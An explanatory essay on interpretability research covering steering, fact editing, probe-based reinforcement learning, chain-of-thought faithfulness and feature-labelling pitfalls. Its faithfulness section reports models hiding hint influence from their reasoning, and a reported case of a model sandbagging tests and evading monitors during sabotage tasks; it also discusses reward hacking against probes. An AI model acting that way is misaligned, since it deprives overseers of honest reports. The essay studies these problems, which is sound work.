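Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench was unfair to sparse autoencoders. When they selected and labelled features with their own supervised method, the autoencoders scored close to LoRA, so poor feature selection is a likely cause of the low scores in the table. But LoRA scored below prompting, so matching it would not be enough to pass the test that Orgad and colleagues propose.

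AxBench is also only indirect evidence about factual errors. A developer can get a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge by asking for it in the prompt, but can't put the right capital in the prompt without already knowing it. If steering towards truth worked, it would therefore be more useful than steering towards a topic.

### Editing facts

When a developer does know the right answer, one option is to change the weights that produce the wrong one. The editing method of Meng and colleagues builds on their view of an MLP layer as a lookup table. A matrix W turns a key k, for the subject, into a value, for its remembered properties. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researchers first search for a value z* that makes the model answer "Paris". They then need a new matrix W′ that returns z* for the Space Needle's key, k*:

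W′ = W + (z* − Wk*)uᵀ, where uᵀk* = 1

Multiplying W′ by k* gives Wk* + (z* − Wk*), which is z*. For any other key k, the output changes by (z* − Wk*)(uᵀk). The method therefore chooses u so that uᵀk is small for keys common in ordinary text, which limits the damage to other facts.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing did not predict which layer was best to edit, although it had seemed useful for this. They compared the layers where tracing located a fact with the layers where editing it worked best. Some layers were better to edit than others, but knowing where tracing had located a particular fact added almost nothing to the prediction.

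Tracing finds activations that can restore an answer the model already gives, whereas editing finds weights that can produce a new one. Since every layer adds to the same running total, a change in one layer can override information from another. A developer could find a good layer to edit by trying several, without tracing.

Although the location of individual facts was a poor guide to applying the method, interpretability still helped researchers design it. The idea of an MLP layer as a lookup table determined the form of the edit, and Orgad and colleagues include editing methods based on that idea among their examples of actionable research.

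Editing corrects only errors that someone has already found. Yu and colleagues tried a broader repair that targets both steps where recall can fail, and reported that it worked better than the methods they compared it with. The practical benefit depends on how much more such a repair improves accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions, particularly for facts not in the training examples.

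### Missed emergencies

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a medical study, is the most direct test of whether steering can correct errors that a probe detects. The researchers gave language models 400 short cases and asked them to identify patients who needed action, such as an ambulance or a call to a doctor. A physician wrote 200 of the cases, and the other 200 were real messages from an American public health insurance programme with identifying details removed. Three physicians judged each case, classing 144 as hazards and 256 as benign.

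One of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B, detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45% sensitivity) and falsely flagged 40 of the benign cases. A probe trained on the model's activations separated hazards from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues describe the difference as a 53-point gap between the model's internal knowledge and its output, and they tried four ways to close it.

The researchers first steered Steerling-8B, a model whose calculations pass through 33,732 named medical concepts. A user can set any of these concepts to a chosen level. For each type of hazard, they selected 20 associated concepts and tried several levels.

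The remaining three methods used Qwen. In the first, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer and fixed 20 hazard features at their average level in correctly detected hazards. In the other two, they added a direction at a single layer. They used the logit lens to choose layer 22 for one, and chose layer 23 for the other because the probe worked best there. At both layers, the direction was the average activation for detected hazards minus the average for missed ones, scaled to length one. These two methods are therefore almost the same, so their similar results are not surprising.

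| | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts at the best level | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, direction at layer 22, α = 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, direction at layer 23, α = 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction, α = 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
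| Qwen, direction at layer 23, α = 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The Steerling figures cover only hazards in the physician-written cases. Steerling did best with its hazard concepts set to zero, which should have made it less likely to detect a hazard. Setting random concepts to zero worked about as well, so the corrections probably came from disturbing the model rather than from anything specific to hazards.

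The strongest steering of Qwen produced the best result. It corrected only 19 of the 79 original misses and turned 4 correct detections into misses, raising sensitivity from 45% to 56% (80 of 144).

### How much did the model know?

The 53-point gap comes from subtracting a sensitivity, which is measured at a single threshold, from an AUROC, which covers all thresholds. Comparing accuracies is fairer. Qwen classified 281 of the 400 cases correctly (70%), and the probe's accuracy at its best layer was 96%, a gap of 26 points.

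Part of that gap comes from how the researchers read Qwen's answers. They searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" and counted a hazard as missed if none appeared. But Qwen often addressed the care coordinator instead of the patient, with phrases like "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A refined search that allowed for this raised sensitivity from 45% to 73% and reduced the number of hazards counted as missed from 79 to 39.

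The origin of the cases may also have helped the probe. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazards but only 68 of the 256 benign cases. Suppose a detector knew nothing about medicine and gave every physician-written case a score of 1 and every real message a score of 0. Its AUROC would be

(132/144 × 188/256) + ½ × (132/144 × 68/256 + 12/144 × 188/256) ≈ 0.83

The second term covers ties. This detector would classify 80% of the cases correctly, which is better than Qwen did under the original search. A probe that recognised the difference in writing style could therefore score well without detecting danger.

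Style alone can't explain an AUROC of 0.982, but vocabulary might explain much of the rest. The probe already reached 0.964 at the earliest layer Basu and colleagues examined, where the model has done very little processing. They also averaged the activations over all the words of each case, so the probe at that layer received something close to a list of the words used. Words such as "overdose" would improve the probe's accuracy whether or not the model had understood the case. In AxBench, a classifier that only counted words reached an average AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.94 for a probe.

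Training and testing a probe only on physician-written cases would remove the difference in where the cases came from, and comparing the probe with a word-counting classifier would show how much the activations add beyond word counts. Without these comparisons, the study shows that the cases contain enough information to identify hazards, but not that Qwen had worked out which patients were in danger.

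### How well did steering work?

Steering probably looks better in these results than it would on new patients. Basu and colleagues calculated the direction from the 65 detected and 79 missed hazards, then tested it on the same cases. They describe no separate test set for this method. An activation in Qwen contains 3,584 numbers, so a direction based on 144 cases will partly reflect chance features of those cases. This makes the net gain of 15 cases less certain, but it doesn't weaken the conclusion that steering left most errors in place.

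The original search for key phrases also affects the direction, because the refined search found a suitable warning in about half of the 79 misses. The difference between the two averages may therefore reflect how Qwen words a warning as well as whether it gives one. Some of the 19 corrections could be answers that changed from "contact the patient's provider" to "call your doctor". Basu and colleagues reply that they used the same search before and after steering, so it did not bias the comparison, but this doesn't rule out a change in wording.

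The paper also gives no false-alarm rates for the steered models, although steering might easily increase them. If a linear detector reads the activation after steering, its score is

w·(h + αv) + b = (w·h + b) + α(w·v)

Steering adds the same term for every case, so it raises the scores of hazards and benign cases equally. This has the same effect as lowering the threshold for a warning. Qwen's later layers are not linear, so its behaviour could be more selective than this. But the steering direction was fairly similar to the direction separating hazards from benign cases (a cosine similarity of 0.50, where 1 means identical), so benign cases probably also moved towards a warning. The model may have changed its threshold for a warning (its "criterion" in signal detection theory) without becoming better at telling the cases apart.

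A random direction, used as a control, did clearly worse than the chosen direction. At α = 5, it corrected 3 misses but lost 9 detections. Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time before they could test the random direction at α = 10, the strength that gave their best result.

The sparse autoencoder result is weak evidence about sparse autoencoders in general. The researchers trained theirs on only 62,662 tokens from the 400 cases, and an average of 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active on each token, so it was not very sparse. They suggest that later layers compensated for the changes. The intervention may also have been too weak or have failed to work as intended, because even changing random features altered none of the detections.

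The study by Basu and colleagues lacks an important comparison by the standard of Orgad and colleagues. Basu and colleagues tested a prompt that told Steerling to watch for signs of urgency, but they show the result only in a chart and describe no such test for Qwen. They conclude that steering cannot yet be relied on to correct errors, and recommend trying methods that change the model's weights or using the probe to send doubtful cases to a person.

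### Training with probe scores as rewards

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to change a model's weights. They worked with Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, and studied the same kind of long, detailed answers as Obeso and colleagues. Their method is a form of reinforcement learning, which scores the text a model writes and trains the model to write more text like the text that scored well.

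Scoring facts is normally expensive because someone has to check them. The researchers paid this cost once, in advance. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial Google model, picked out about 5 million names, dates and other checkable claims from Gemma's answers and looked them up on the web. It marked 23% of them as unsupported. The researchers then had Gemma respond to these errors, and Gemini graded many of the responses. Using the results, they trained four probes on Gemma's activations:

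- The localization probe finds the claims in an answer.
- The classification probe estimates whether each claim is unsupported.
- The correction probe estimates whether a proposed correction replaces the error with something true.
- The retraction probe estimates whether a retraction properly withdraws the error.

During training, Gemma writes an answer and the probes flag a claim, such as a wrong date. Gemma then has to keep the claim, correct it or withdraw it. If it corrects or withdraws the claim, the matching probe scores the response. The original Gemma also checks that the response is readable and specific, because otherwise a vague retraction could easily earn a reward. A successful correction can earn a higher reward than a retraction.

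Optimising a model against a probe can make the probe less reliable, because training reinforces anything that raises the score, including text or activations that mislead the probe. The researchers reduced this risk by running the probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The copy reads the text that the model in training writes, so that model can't raise its score by changing its activations alone. After training, the probes worked about equally well on the activations of the new model and the original, which suggests that training had not made the probes less reliable.

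The researchers tested the model on 999 new prompts about biography, medicine, law and academic citations. When the probes flagged a claim, the model could insert a correction or retraction into its answer and continue writing. For the main result, it wrote 32 responses to each flagged claim, and the probes helped select one. The table counts unsupported claims that remained after corrections and retractions.

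| | Unsupported claims per answer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Original model with monitoring and inserted corrections | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained model alone | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model with monitoring and inserted corrections | 7.4 | 58% |

The 31% and the counts come from averaging the three runs that Prasad and colleagues report for each version.

Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a summary by the company where the researchers work, divides the 58% into three parts. Ten points come from the trained model making fewer errors in the first place. Another 35 come from the effect of inserted corrections on the rest of the answer. The remaining 12.5 come from errors the model corrected or withdrew, minus the true claims it wrongly changed or withdrew.

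The largest part of the improvement therefore comes from letting the model read its own corrections. If it fixes an early error, it may avoid later claims that would have built on that error. It may also become more cautious, as answers with inserted corrections averaged about 59 claims, compared with 64 from the original model. But new errors fell from 15.8 to 9.6 per answer, more than the drop in claims alone could explain.

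This effect needs little training. Inserting corrections into the original model's answers already reduced errors in the rest of those answers by about a quarter. Training made the clearest difference in how the model responded to flagged errors. Without inserted corrections, the original model successfully corrected or withdrew 17% of the errors that the probes caught, compared with 52% for the trained model.

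### Does it beat the alternatives?

Prasad and colleagues made one of the comparisons that Orgad and colleagues ask for by fine-tuning Gemma directly on the examples used to train the correction and retraction probes. With monitoring and inserted corrections, the fine-tuned model reduced unsupported claims by 39%, better than the original model's 31% but well below 58%. Without them, it made no fewer errors than the original. The researchers ran this comparison only once, and fine-tuning used far fewer examples than reinforcement learning did.

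They also compared the probes with Gemma's own judgment. They had the original model write 256 responses to each flagged error, then used either the probes or Gemma's ratings from 1 to 10 to help choose one. Using the probes raised the share of errors handled properly from 17% to 34%, while using Gemma's ratings raised it to only 22%. The possible responses were the same in both cases, so this is good evidence that the activations contained useful information that the model did not express when asked.

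Monitoring the original model also depends on probes, so the 31% it achieved doesn't show what a black-box method could do. A fairer test would compare the probes with flagging claims by semantic entropy, or even at random, and inserting corrections in the same way. If random flags gave much of the same benefit, the model might simply be responding to reminders that it makes mistakes. The reported baselines also don't include a plain instruction to state only facts the model is sure of.

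The probes' main advantage over checking claims on the web is cost. Prasad and colleagues estimate that they spent $3,818 computing rewards over the first 300 training steps, and that Gemini with web search would have cost at least $344,064. That comparison leaves out the cost of labelling the probes' training data. Checking 5 million claims twice in batches of ten, and grading about 660,000 responses, would cost roughly $58,000 at the same price per request. Including this estimate reduces the method's cost advantage for a single training run from about 90 times cheaper to about six times. The saving grows if developers reuse the probes.

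### Who judged the answers

Gemini judged the test answers with the same instructions and web search that it had used to label the training data. If it tends to mark obscure but true claims as unsupported, the probes will have learned to do the same, and a model that avoids such claims will look more accurate than it is. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand but don't give an error rate. They acknowledge that reusing the same judge makes most labels consistent by design.

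Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result because it sells interpretability tools, and it advertises its platform on the same page as the summary. An independent team could test the method with a different judge, ideally people who don't know which model wrote each answer.

The number of unsupported claims can also fall without the number of true ones rising. In the final system, the probes caught 56% of the errors the model wrote. The model replaced 22% of the caught errors with correct information, withdrew 36% and mishandled the other 42%. When the model withdraws an error, the reader is no longer misled by it but still has to find the answer elsewhere.

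The trained model also changed or withdrew virtually all of the true claims that the probes wrongly flagged, about one per answer, whereas the original model had kept 38% of them. This is expected, because training gave no reward for keeping a flagged claim. The 58% figure already counts these changes and withdrawals as errors.

In about 3% of answers, a correction disrupted the rest of the text. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real court case, the model first corrected an invented detail about a raid on a logging operation. Later it wrote that it had never heard of the case, but kept discussing it and retracting its statements.

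Other abilities changed little. In a blind comparison, Gemini rated the trained model's answers better 51% of the time, and most benchmark scores moved by one point or less. The largest change was a drop from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. The drop is small, but it is a reason to check whether the trained model has become less accurate on short factual questions.

### Why training may succeed where steering fails

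Steering adds the same vector to a model's activations for every question. A direction that separates true answers from false ones might identify "BMW" as the wrong manufacturer for the Volvo B58, but it can't supply the correct answer, "Volvo Buses". Each error needs a different correction, and a single direction doesn't contain that information. Reinforcement learning adjusts many weights, so the model can learn to respond differently to different errors, including by withdrawing a claim when it has no better answer.

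The two approaches also use probes differently. Steering uses the probe's direction to control the model, but AxBench shows that a direction can be good for detection and still be bad for control. In Prasad and colleagues' method, the probe only has to recognise a good response after the model has written it, and reinforcement learning then changes the weights to make such responses more common. Choosing the best of many responses works for the same reason, without changing the weights or activations.

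It is less clear why a model would fail to use information in its activations. Goodfire suggests that the model may not determine whether the user wants facts or fiction, since it learned to write both, or that earlier training may have rewarded confident answers whether or not they were true. The model may also check a fact at a stage that has too little influence on its answer. Reinforcement learning could help in each case, but Prasad and colleagues have not established which applies.

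The studies don't show that training is better than steering, because Basu and colleagues steered a 7-billion-weight model on medical cases, while Prasad and colleagues trained a 12-billion-weight model on long factual answers. A direct test would apply both approaches to one model, with the same probe and questions, and would include a carefully written prompt. It should also report errors about well-known subjects separately, because probes often miss them. If a probe gives a false claim a good score, training will reward the model for making it.

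## How can a convincing explanation misdescribe the model?

Researchers can test a probe on questions with known answers. Explanations are harder to test because nobody has a correct account of how the model reached its answer to compare them with. One way around this is to add something to a question and see whether the model's answer changes. If it does, researchers know one thing that a faithful explanation should mention.

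### The hint test

The hint test applies this idea to the reasoning that models write. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it as follows:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question, and record its answer and its chain of thought.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. Count the hint as influential if the model changes its answer to the one in the hint.
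4. In those cases only, check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The result is a rate:

acknowledgement rate = (influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all influenced answers)

If hints change 30 answers and the model acknowledges the hint in 12 of those cases, the rate is 40%.

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues put misleading cues into prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention the cues in their reasoning. Two years later, Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. According to Young, when a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so detail is not a sign that an explanation is faithful.

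Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions on academic subjects. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size only weakly predicted its rate. Young judged acknowledgement in two ways. Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Separately, a program accepted any reasoning that contained a telltale phrase, such as "the professor said", and three other models voted on the rest.

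| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged (Sonnet) | Acknowledged (phrases and vote) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key appears in the question's data | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from a stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
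| All | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods differ by 43 points for the professor hint, probably because a phrase search counts any mention of the hint. A model might write that the professor favours B and then give textbook reasons for B, but leave out that the hint changed its answer. Noticing the mention of the professor gives a reader some warning, but anyone who relies on the textbook reasons is misled.

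Acknowledgement rates also depend on the hints and the judging method, which makes studies hard to compare. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the 39% from 2025. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

Some of the changed answers may have had nothing to do with the hint, in which case the model was right not to mention it. In a sixth condition, Young moved a wrong answer to the top of the list without adding any text, and the models switched to it in 186 of 5,976 runs. If each of the other hints also came with 186 chance switches, these would make up only 9% of the answers counted as influenced overall, but 29% of those for the hint about an earlier answer. Excluding them could raise the rate at which models mention that hint from 36% to about 50%. Repeating each question with an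 irrelevant sentence instead of the hint would show how many switches to exclude.

Users often read only the final answer, which reveals less than the chain of thought. Using a rougher keyword search, Young found that about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, though some final answers may be too short to include it.

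A model can also pass the hint test and still misdescribe the rest of its reasoning, because the test covers only the planted cue. A model that does well with one kind of cue may also do badly with another. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

### Tasks that need written reasoning

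One reply to these results is that the hint test uses questions a model can answer without writing anything. A model needs no working to choose B because a professor chose it, so its written reasoning doesn't have to match how it chose the answer. If a task has too many steps to complete without writing, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them. For example, a model that multiplies two ten-digit numbers probably depends on its written working, so changing a digit in that working should change the product.

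Researchers can test directly whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them, then looked at whether the answers changed. If an answer stayed the same, the model did not need the removed or altered part to reach it. The effect varied substantially between tasks.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra offers some tentative support for the reply. It reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect what a model is doing from its chain of thought, even if that text leaves out much of the process. Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests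 without being detected, and it sometimes got past internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

However, OpenAI found no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text. OpenAI infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. This is OpenAI's judgment of its own model, and it depends on how well OpenAI can detect concealed reasoning. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitors, so it shows more about what Astra can do than what it usually does.

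Models can also complete some steps without writing them out. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Claude wrote only the sentence, but the researchers found "nine" and then "seven" in its activations. The reply therefore applies only to tasks with more steps than a model can complete without writing them out, and many factual questions, such as the one about Australia's capital, have fewer.

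### Explanations that fit a random model

Explanations built by researchers can be just as misleading. A saliency map highlights the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a model, such as the head and wings in a photograph it classified as a bird. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, and some methods still produced nearly the same maps. A classifier with random weights can't recognise birds, so these maps can't have shown how the trained one did. A map that mostly traces the outlines in a photograph will look convincing whatever the model has learned, because a person would look at the outlines too. Barez and colleagues see similar arguments in later debates over whether attention patterns explain a language model's output.

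The same check helps with sparse autoencoder features. Researchers often ask a language model to describe a feature, then score the description by how well it predicts when the feature is active. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, cite evidence that such scores can be high even for random structure. Suppose a description scores 0.80 on the trained model, and descriptions of features from a randomised model average 0.75. Most of the score then reflects patterns in the text or generous scoring, and only the 0.05 difference could reflect what the model learned.

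Randomising a model's weights can expose a bad explanation, but passing this test doesn't show that an explanation is correct. If the explanation changes when the weights do, it depends on the model in some way, but it may still describe the model wrongly.

### Labels that fit one dataset

In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues reported a different problem in BERT, an early language model from Google. Some features appeared to represent a clear concept in one dataset but a different concept in another.

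A convincing explanation can misdescribe the model when researchers name a feature using texts that are too similar. Suppose they use travel guides, and the passages that activate the feature most all mention Sydney, Melbourne or Canberra. The obvious label is "Australia". But in sports reports, the same feature might be most active on cricket matches between India and England. The researchers could not have discovered this from the travel guides if none of them mentioned cricket.

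Joshi and colleagues point out that researchers can separate two concepts only if they have seen one change without the other. If every favourable review in a dataset is about a film and every unfavourable one is about a restaurant, a feature for praise and a feature for films will look identical. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet.

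Researchers can catch a faulty label by writing it down and then testing it on held-out text from a different source. The test should include near misses, such as passages about New Zealand and passages about Australia that don't name a city. A label that passes predicts when the feature is active but, as Joshi and colleagues point out, this doesn't confirm that the feature affects the model's answers.

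### Several circuits for one behaviour

An intervention can support more than one explanation. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed that several incompatible circuits can explain the same behaviour. A circuit is a set of components supposed to produce a behaviour, such as naming a capital.

A simple invented example shows how researchers could disagree. Two attention heads each add 3 points to the score for "Canberra", and the model gives that answer if they add at least 2 points in total.

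| Heads left on | Points added | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 6 | Canberra |
| Head 1 only | 3 | Canberra |
| Head 2 only | 3 | Canberra |
| Neither | 0 | Sydney |

When two attention heads can each produce the answer alone, correctly run experiments can still mislead researchers. Someone who leaves only head 1 on will conclude that it produces the answer, and someone who leaves only head 2 on will conclude the same about head 2. A third researcher who switches off head 1 and sees no change may decide that it is irrelevant. They need to switch off both heads to discover that each is a backup for the other. Two heads have only four on-off combinations, but 30 components have more than a billion, so researchers can't try them all.

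Joshi and colleagues use a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to describe what different kinds of evidence can support. In the case of "Canberra", it distinguishes three claims:

- Observation: activations at some layer predict whether the model will answer "Canberra". This shows that the information is there.
- Intervention: changing those activations changes how often the model answers "Canberra". This shows that the change has an effect on the prompts tested, but not that the researcher has found the only mechanism or that the effect will occur on other prompts.
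- Counterfactual: on this particular prompt, the model would have answered "Sydney" if the activations had been different in a specified way.

Joshi and colleagues complain that researchers often describe observations as if they were interventions or counterfactuals. They also consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Language models are easier to study than patients in this way, because a researcher can run the same prompt again with one change. But it is hard to know what the change means. Replacing some numbers inside the model may alter its representation of Australia, along with anything else those numbers represent.

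Researchers can make an intervention more informative by writing down beforehand which answers should change and which should not. They should remove the proposed circuit as well as isolate it, and compare it with randomly chosen circuits of the same size. If many random circuits work equally well, there is no reason to prefer the proposed one.

### Translating activations into sentences

Some tools use a second language model to translate a model's activations into sentences, which are easier to understand than a list of features or heads. Like Rudin, Afroogh and colleagues object to explanations from a second model, which they consider either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. But researchers can at least check whether the translator uses the activations it receives.

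Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two such tools in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* Both insert activations from a target model into the translator and prompt it with a question, such as which currency a country uses. Patchscopes inserts the activation from a single token and needs no extra training when the target and translator are the same model. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts the activations from every token into a translator trained to answer questions about them.

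The researchers first gave the translator the original text and the question but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B as both target and translator, this text-only version answered 64% of the questions correctly on average. LIT also scored 64%, and Patchscopes scored 38%. With another small model, Ministral, the text-only version scored 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. A good score on these questions therefore can't show that a tool reveals anything about the target beyond the target's input text.

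For a stricter test, Li and colleagues trained target models on three sets of biographies of invented people, which the translator had never seen. In the first set, details such as the country of origin fitted the person's name. In the second, the researchers shuffled the details among the people, and in the third they made up the details too. The table shows how often each method gave the right country.

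| Biographies | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details fit the names | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Details shuffled | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Details made up | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LIT's translator scored 72%, but it was guessing details from people's names, so its answers could misdescribe what the target had learned. When the researchers used activations from a target trained on shuffled details, the translator's answers matched the original details better than the shuffled ones. If the target had learned that an Aiko Tanaka came from Brazil, the translator's answer would probably still be Japan.

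Li and colleagues also reversed the situation, training the translator on made-up biographies that the target had never seen. A faithful translator should have scored zero because the target had not learned these details. LIT scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the type of detail, and Patchscopes between 24% and 50%. Some of Patchscopes' score may be luck, since it produces many outputs and gets credit if any of them contains the answer, but even a lucky guess had to come from the translator.

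These experiments don't prove that activations can't be translated. They used models with about 8 billion weights and took activations only from the first 15 layers, where some details may not have been present yet. Li and colleagues suggest checking future tools directly, using questions that the target and translator answer differently. If the translator switches to the target's answer when it receives the target's activations, it is probably reading them.

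### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, avoid using a second language model. Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. It measures how a small change in an activation at layer ℓ affects the final layer, and averages this over 1,000 prompts:

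J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for positions t′ ≥ t

The result is one matrix for each layer. To read an activation h, the researchers calculate

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ)h))

where norm rescales the numbers, W is the matrix the model itself uses to turn its last activation into word scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words. The logit lens is a simpler version that leaves out J(ℓ), which makes it less reliable in earlier layers.

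J(ℓ) is a fixed matrix, so it can't infer someone's birthplace from their name, as Li and colleagues' translator did. The target model could still make that inference itself, and the lens might then correctly show "Japan".

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the words on the list affect the model's answers. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer, and when the researchers replaced the pattern for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely outputs in 88% of trials.

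They then split the model's usual representation of each concept into the part the lens can read and the rest. The readable part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation, but swapping it worked in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest with equal strength. The lens therefore picks out a small part of the activations with an unusually large influence on what the model reports.

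The best evidence that an explanation of a factual answer describes the model correctly is a swap that changed several answers in a predictable way. Anthropic reports that researchers replaced Claude's internal pattern for "France" with the one for "China" while it answered questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. The answers became "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan". If the replaced pattern had represented only the word "Paris", the swap would probably not have changed all four answers this way.

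But Anthropic also says that recalling simple facts mostly doesn't involve these representations. When the researchers deleted them, Claude still wrote fluently and picked facts out of passages about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning dropped almost to zero. A representation can therefore change an answer that the model would normally produce without it. The lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers.

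Readers can still infer too much from the words in the lens. When Claude was told not to think about something while copying a sentence, it often failed, and "damn" appeared in the lens in 82% of trials. The word never appeared when Claude was told to think about the same thing. These results don't establish that the model noticed its failure and was annoyed. Gurnee and colleagues cautiously suggest that the model may be monitoring itself, but acknowledge that the word could be a response to the instruction instead of the failure. Comparing trials in which the model failed with trials in which it succeeded would help separate these explanations.

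### Testing an explanation of "Canberra"

Suppose a model outputs "Canberra" and explains that the city was chosen as a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne. A researcher instead proposes that feature 812 in the model represents Australia and causes the answer.

The written reason is easy to test. The researcher can ask for a one-word answer with no reasoning. If the model still answers "Canberra" every time, it doesn't need to write out the history to give that answer. The researcher can also replace the history with a false one, in which the country chose Sydney, and see whether the answer changes.

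Feature 812 needs more work. The results in this table are invented.

| Check | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Label features from a model with random weights | Average label score of 0.30, against 0.85 for feature 812 | The score is not just a product of the scoring method |
| Try the label on sports reports | The feature is also active on cricket matches without Australian teams | "Australia" is too narrow a label |
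| Replace the feature with one for Japan | The capital becomes Tokyo and the currency becomes the yen, while answers to arithmetic questions stay the same | The feature can affect answers about the country |
| Replace it with a random feature of equal strength | The answer is still "Canberra" | The effect is not due to general disruption |
| Remove the feature | The answer is still "Canberra" for 18 of 20 wordings of the question | The model usually has another way to reach the answer |

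The researcher can now say that feature 812 responds to Australia and cricket, and that replacing it can redirect the model's answers about the country. But the researcher must drop the claim that the feature causes the answer "Canberra", because the model usually gives the same answer without it. If a developer's model answered "Sydney" instead, and a similar feature were just as unnecessary for that answer, removing the feature would probably not correct the mistake.

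## Do explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

Even an unfaithful explanation can help people decide which answers to accept. To test whether explanations help, researchers show people answers with and without explanations and record the shares of right and wrong answers that people accept. Discrimination is the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, in percentage points.

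Studies of earlier AI systems gave little reason to expect that explanations would help. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that, in previous studies, explanations had improved people's decisions only when the AI system alone was more accurate than both the person and the team. People in those studies could have done better just by agreeing with the system more often. Bansal and colleagues therefore used a system about as accurate as their participants. Explanations made people agree more with the system whether or not it was right, according to the summary of the result in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026).

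### Written reasons

Language models explain their answers in fluent prose, which might work better than the charts and highlighted words of older systems. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, along with answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta was right half the time, but participants didn't know this and never learned whether an answer was correct. Half of Theta's answers came with an explanation of up to 180 words, and half came with three links to sources.

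| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

Participants who saw only an answer accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because Kim and colleagues used only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to sound more likely than the right ones.

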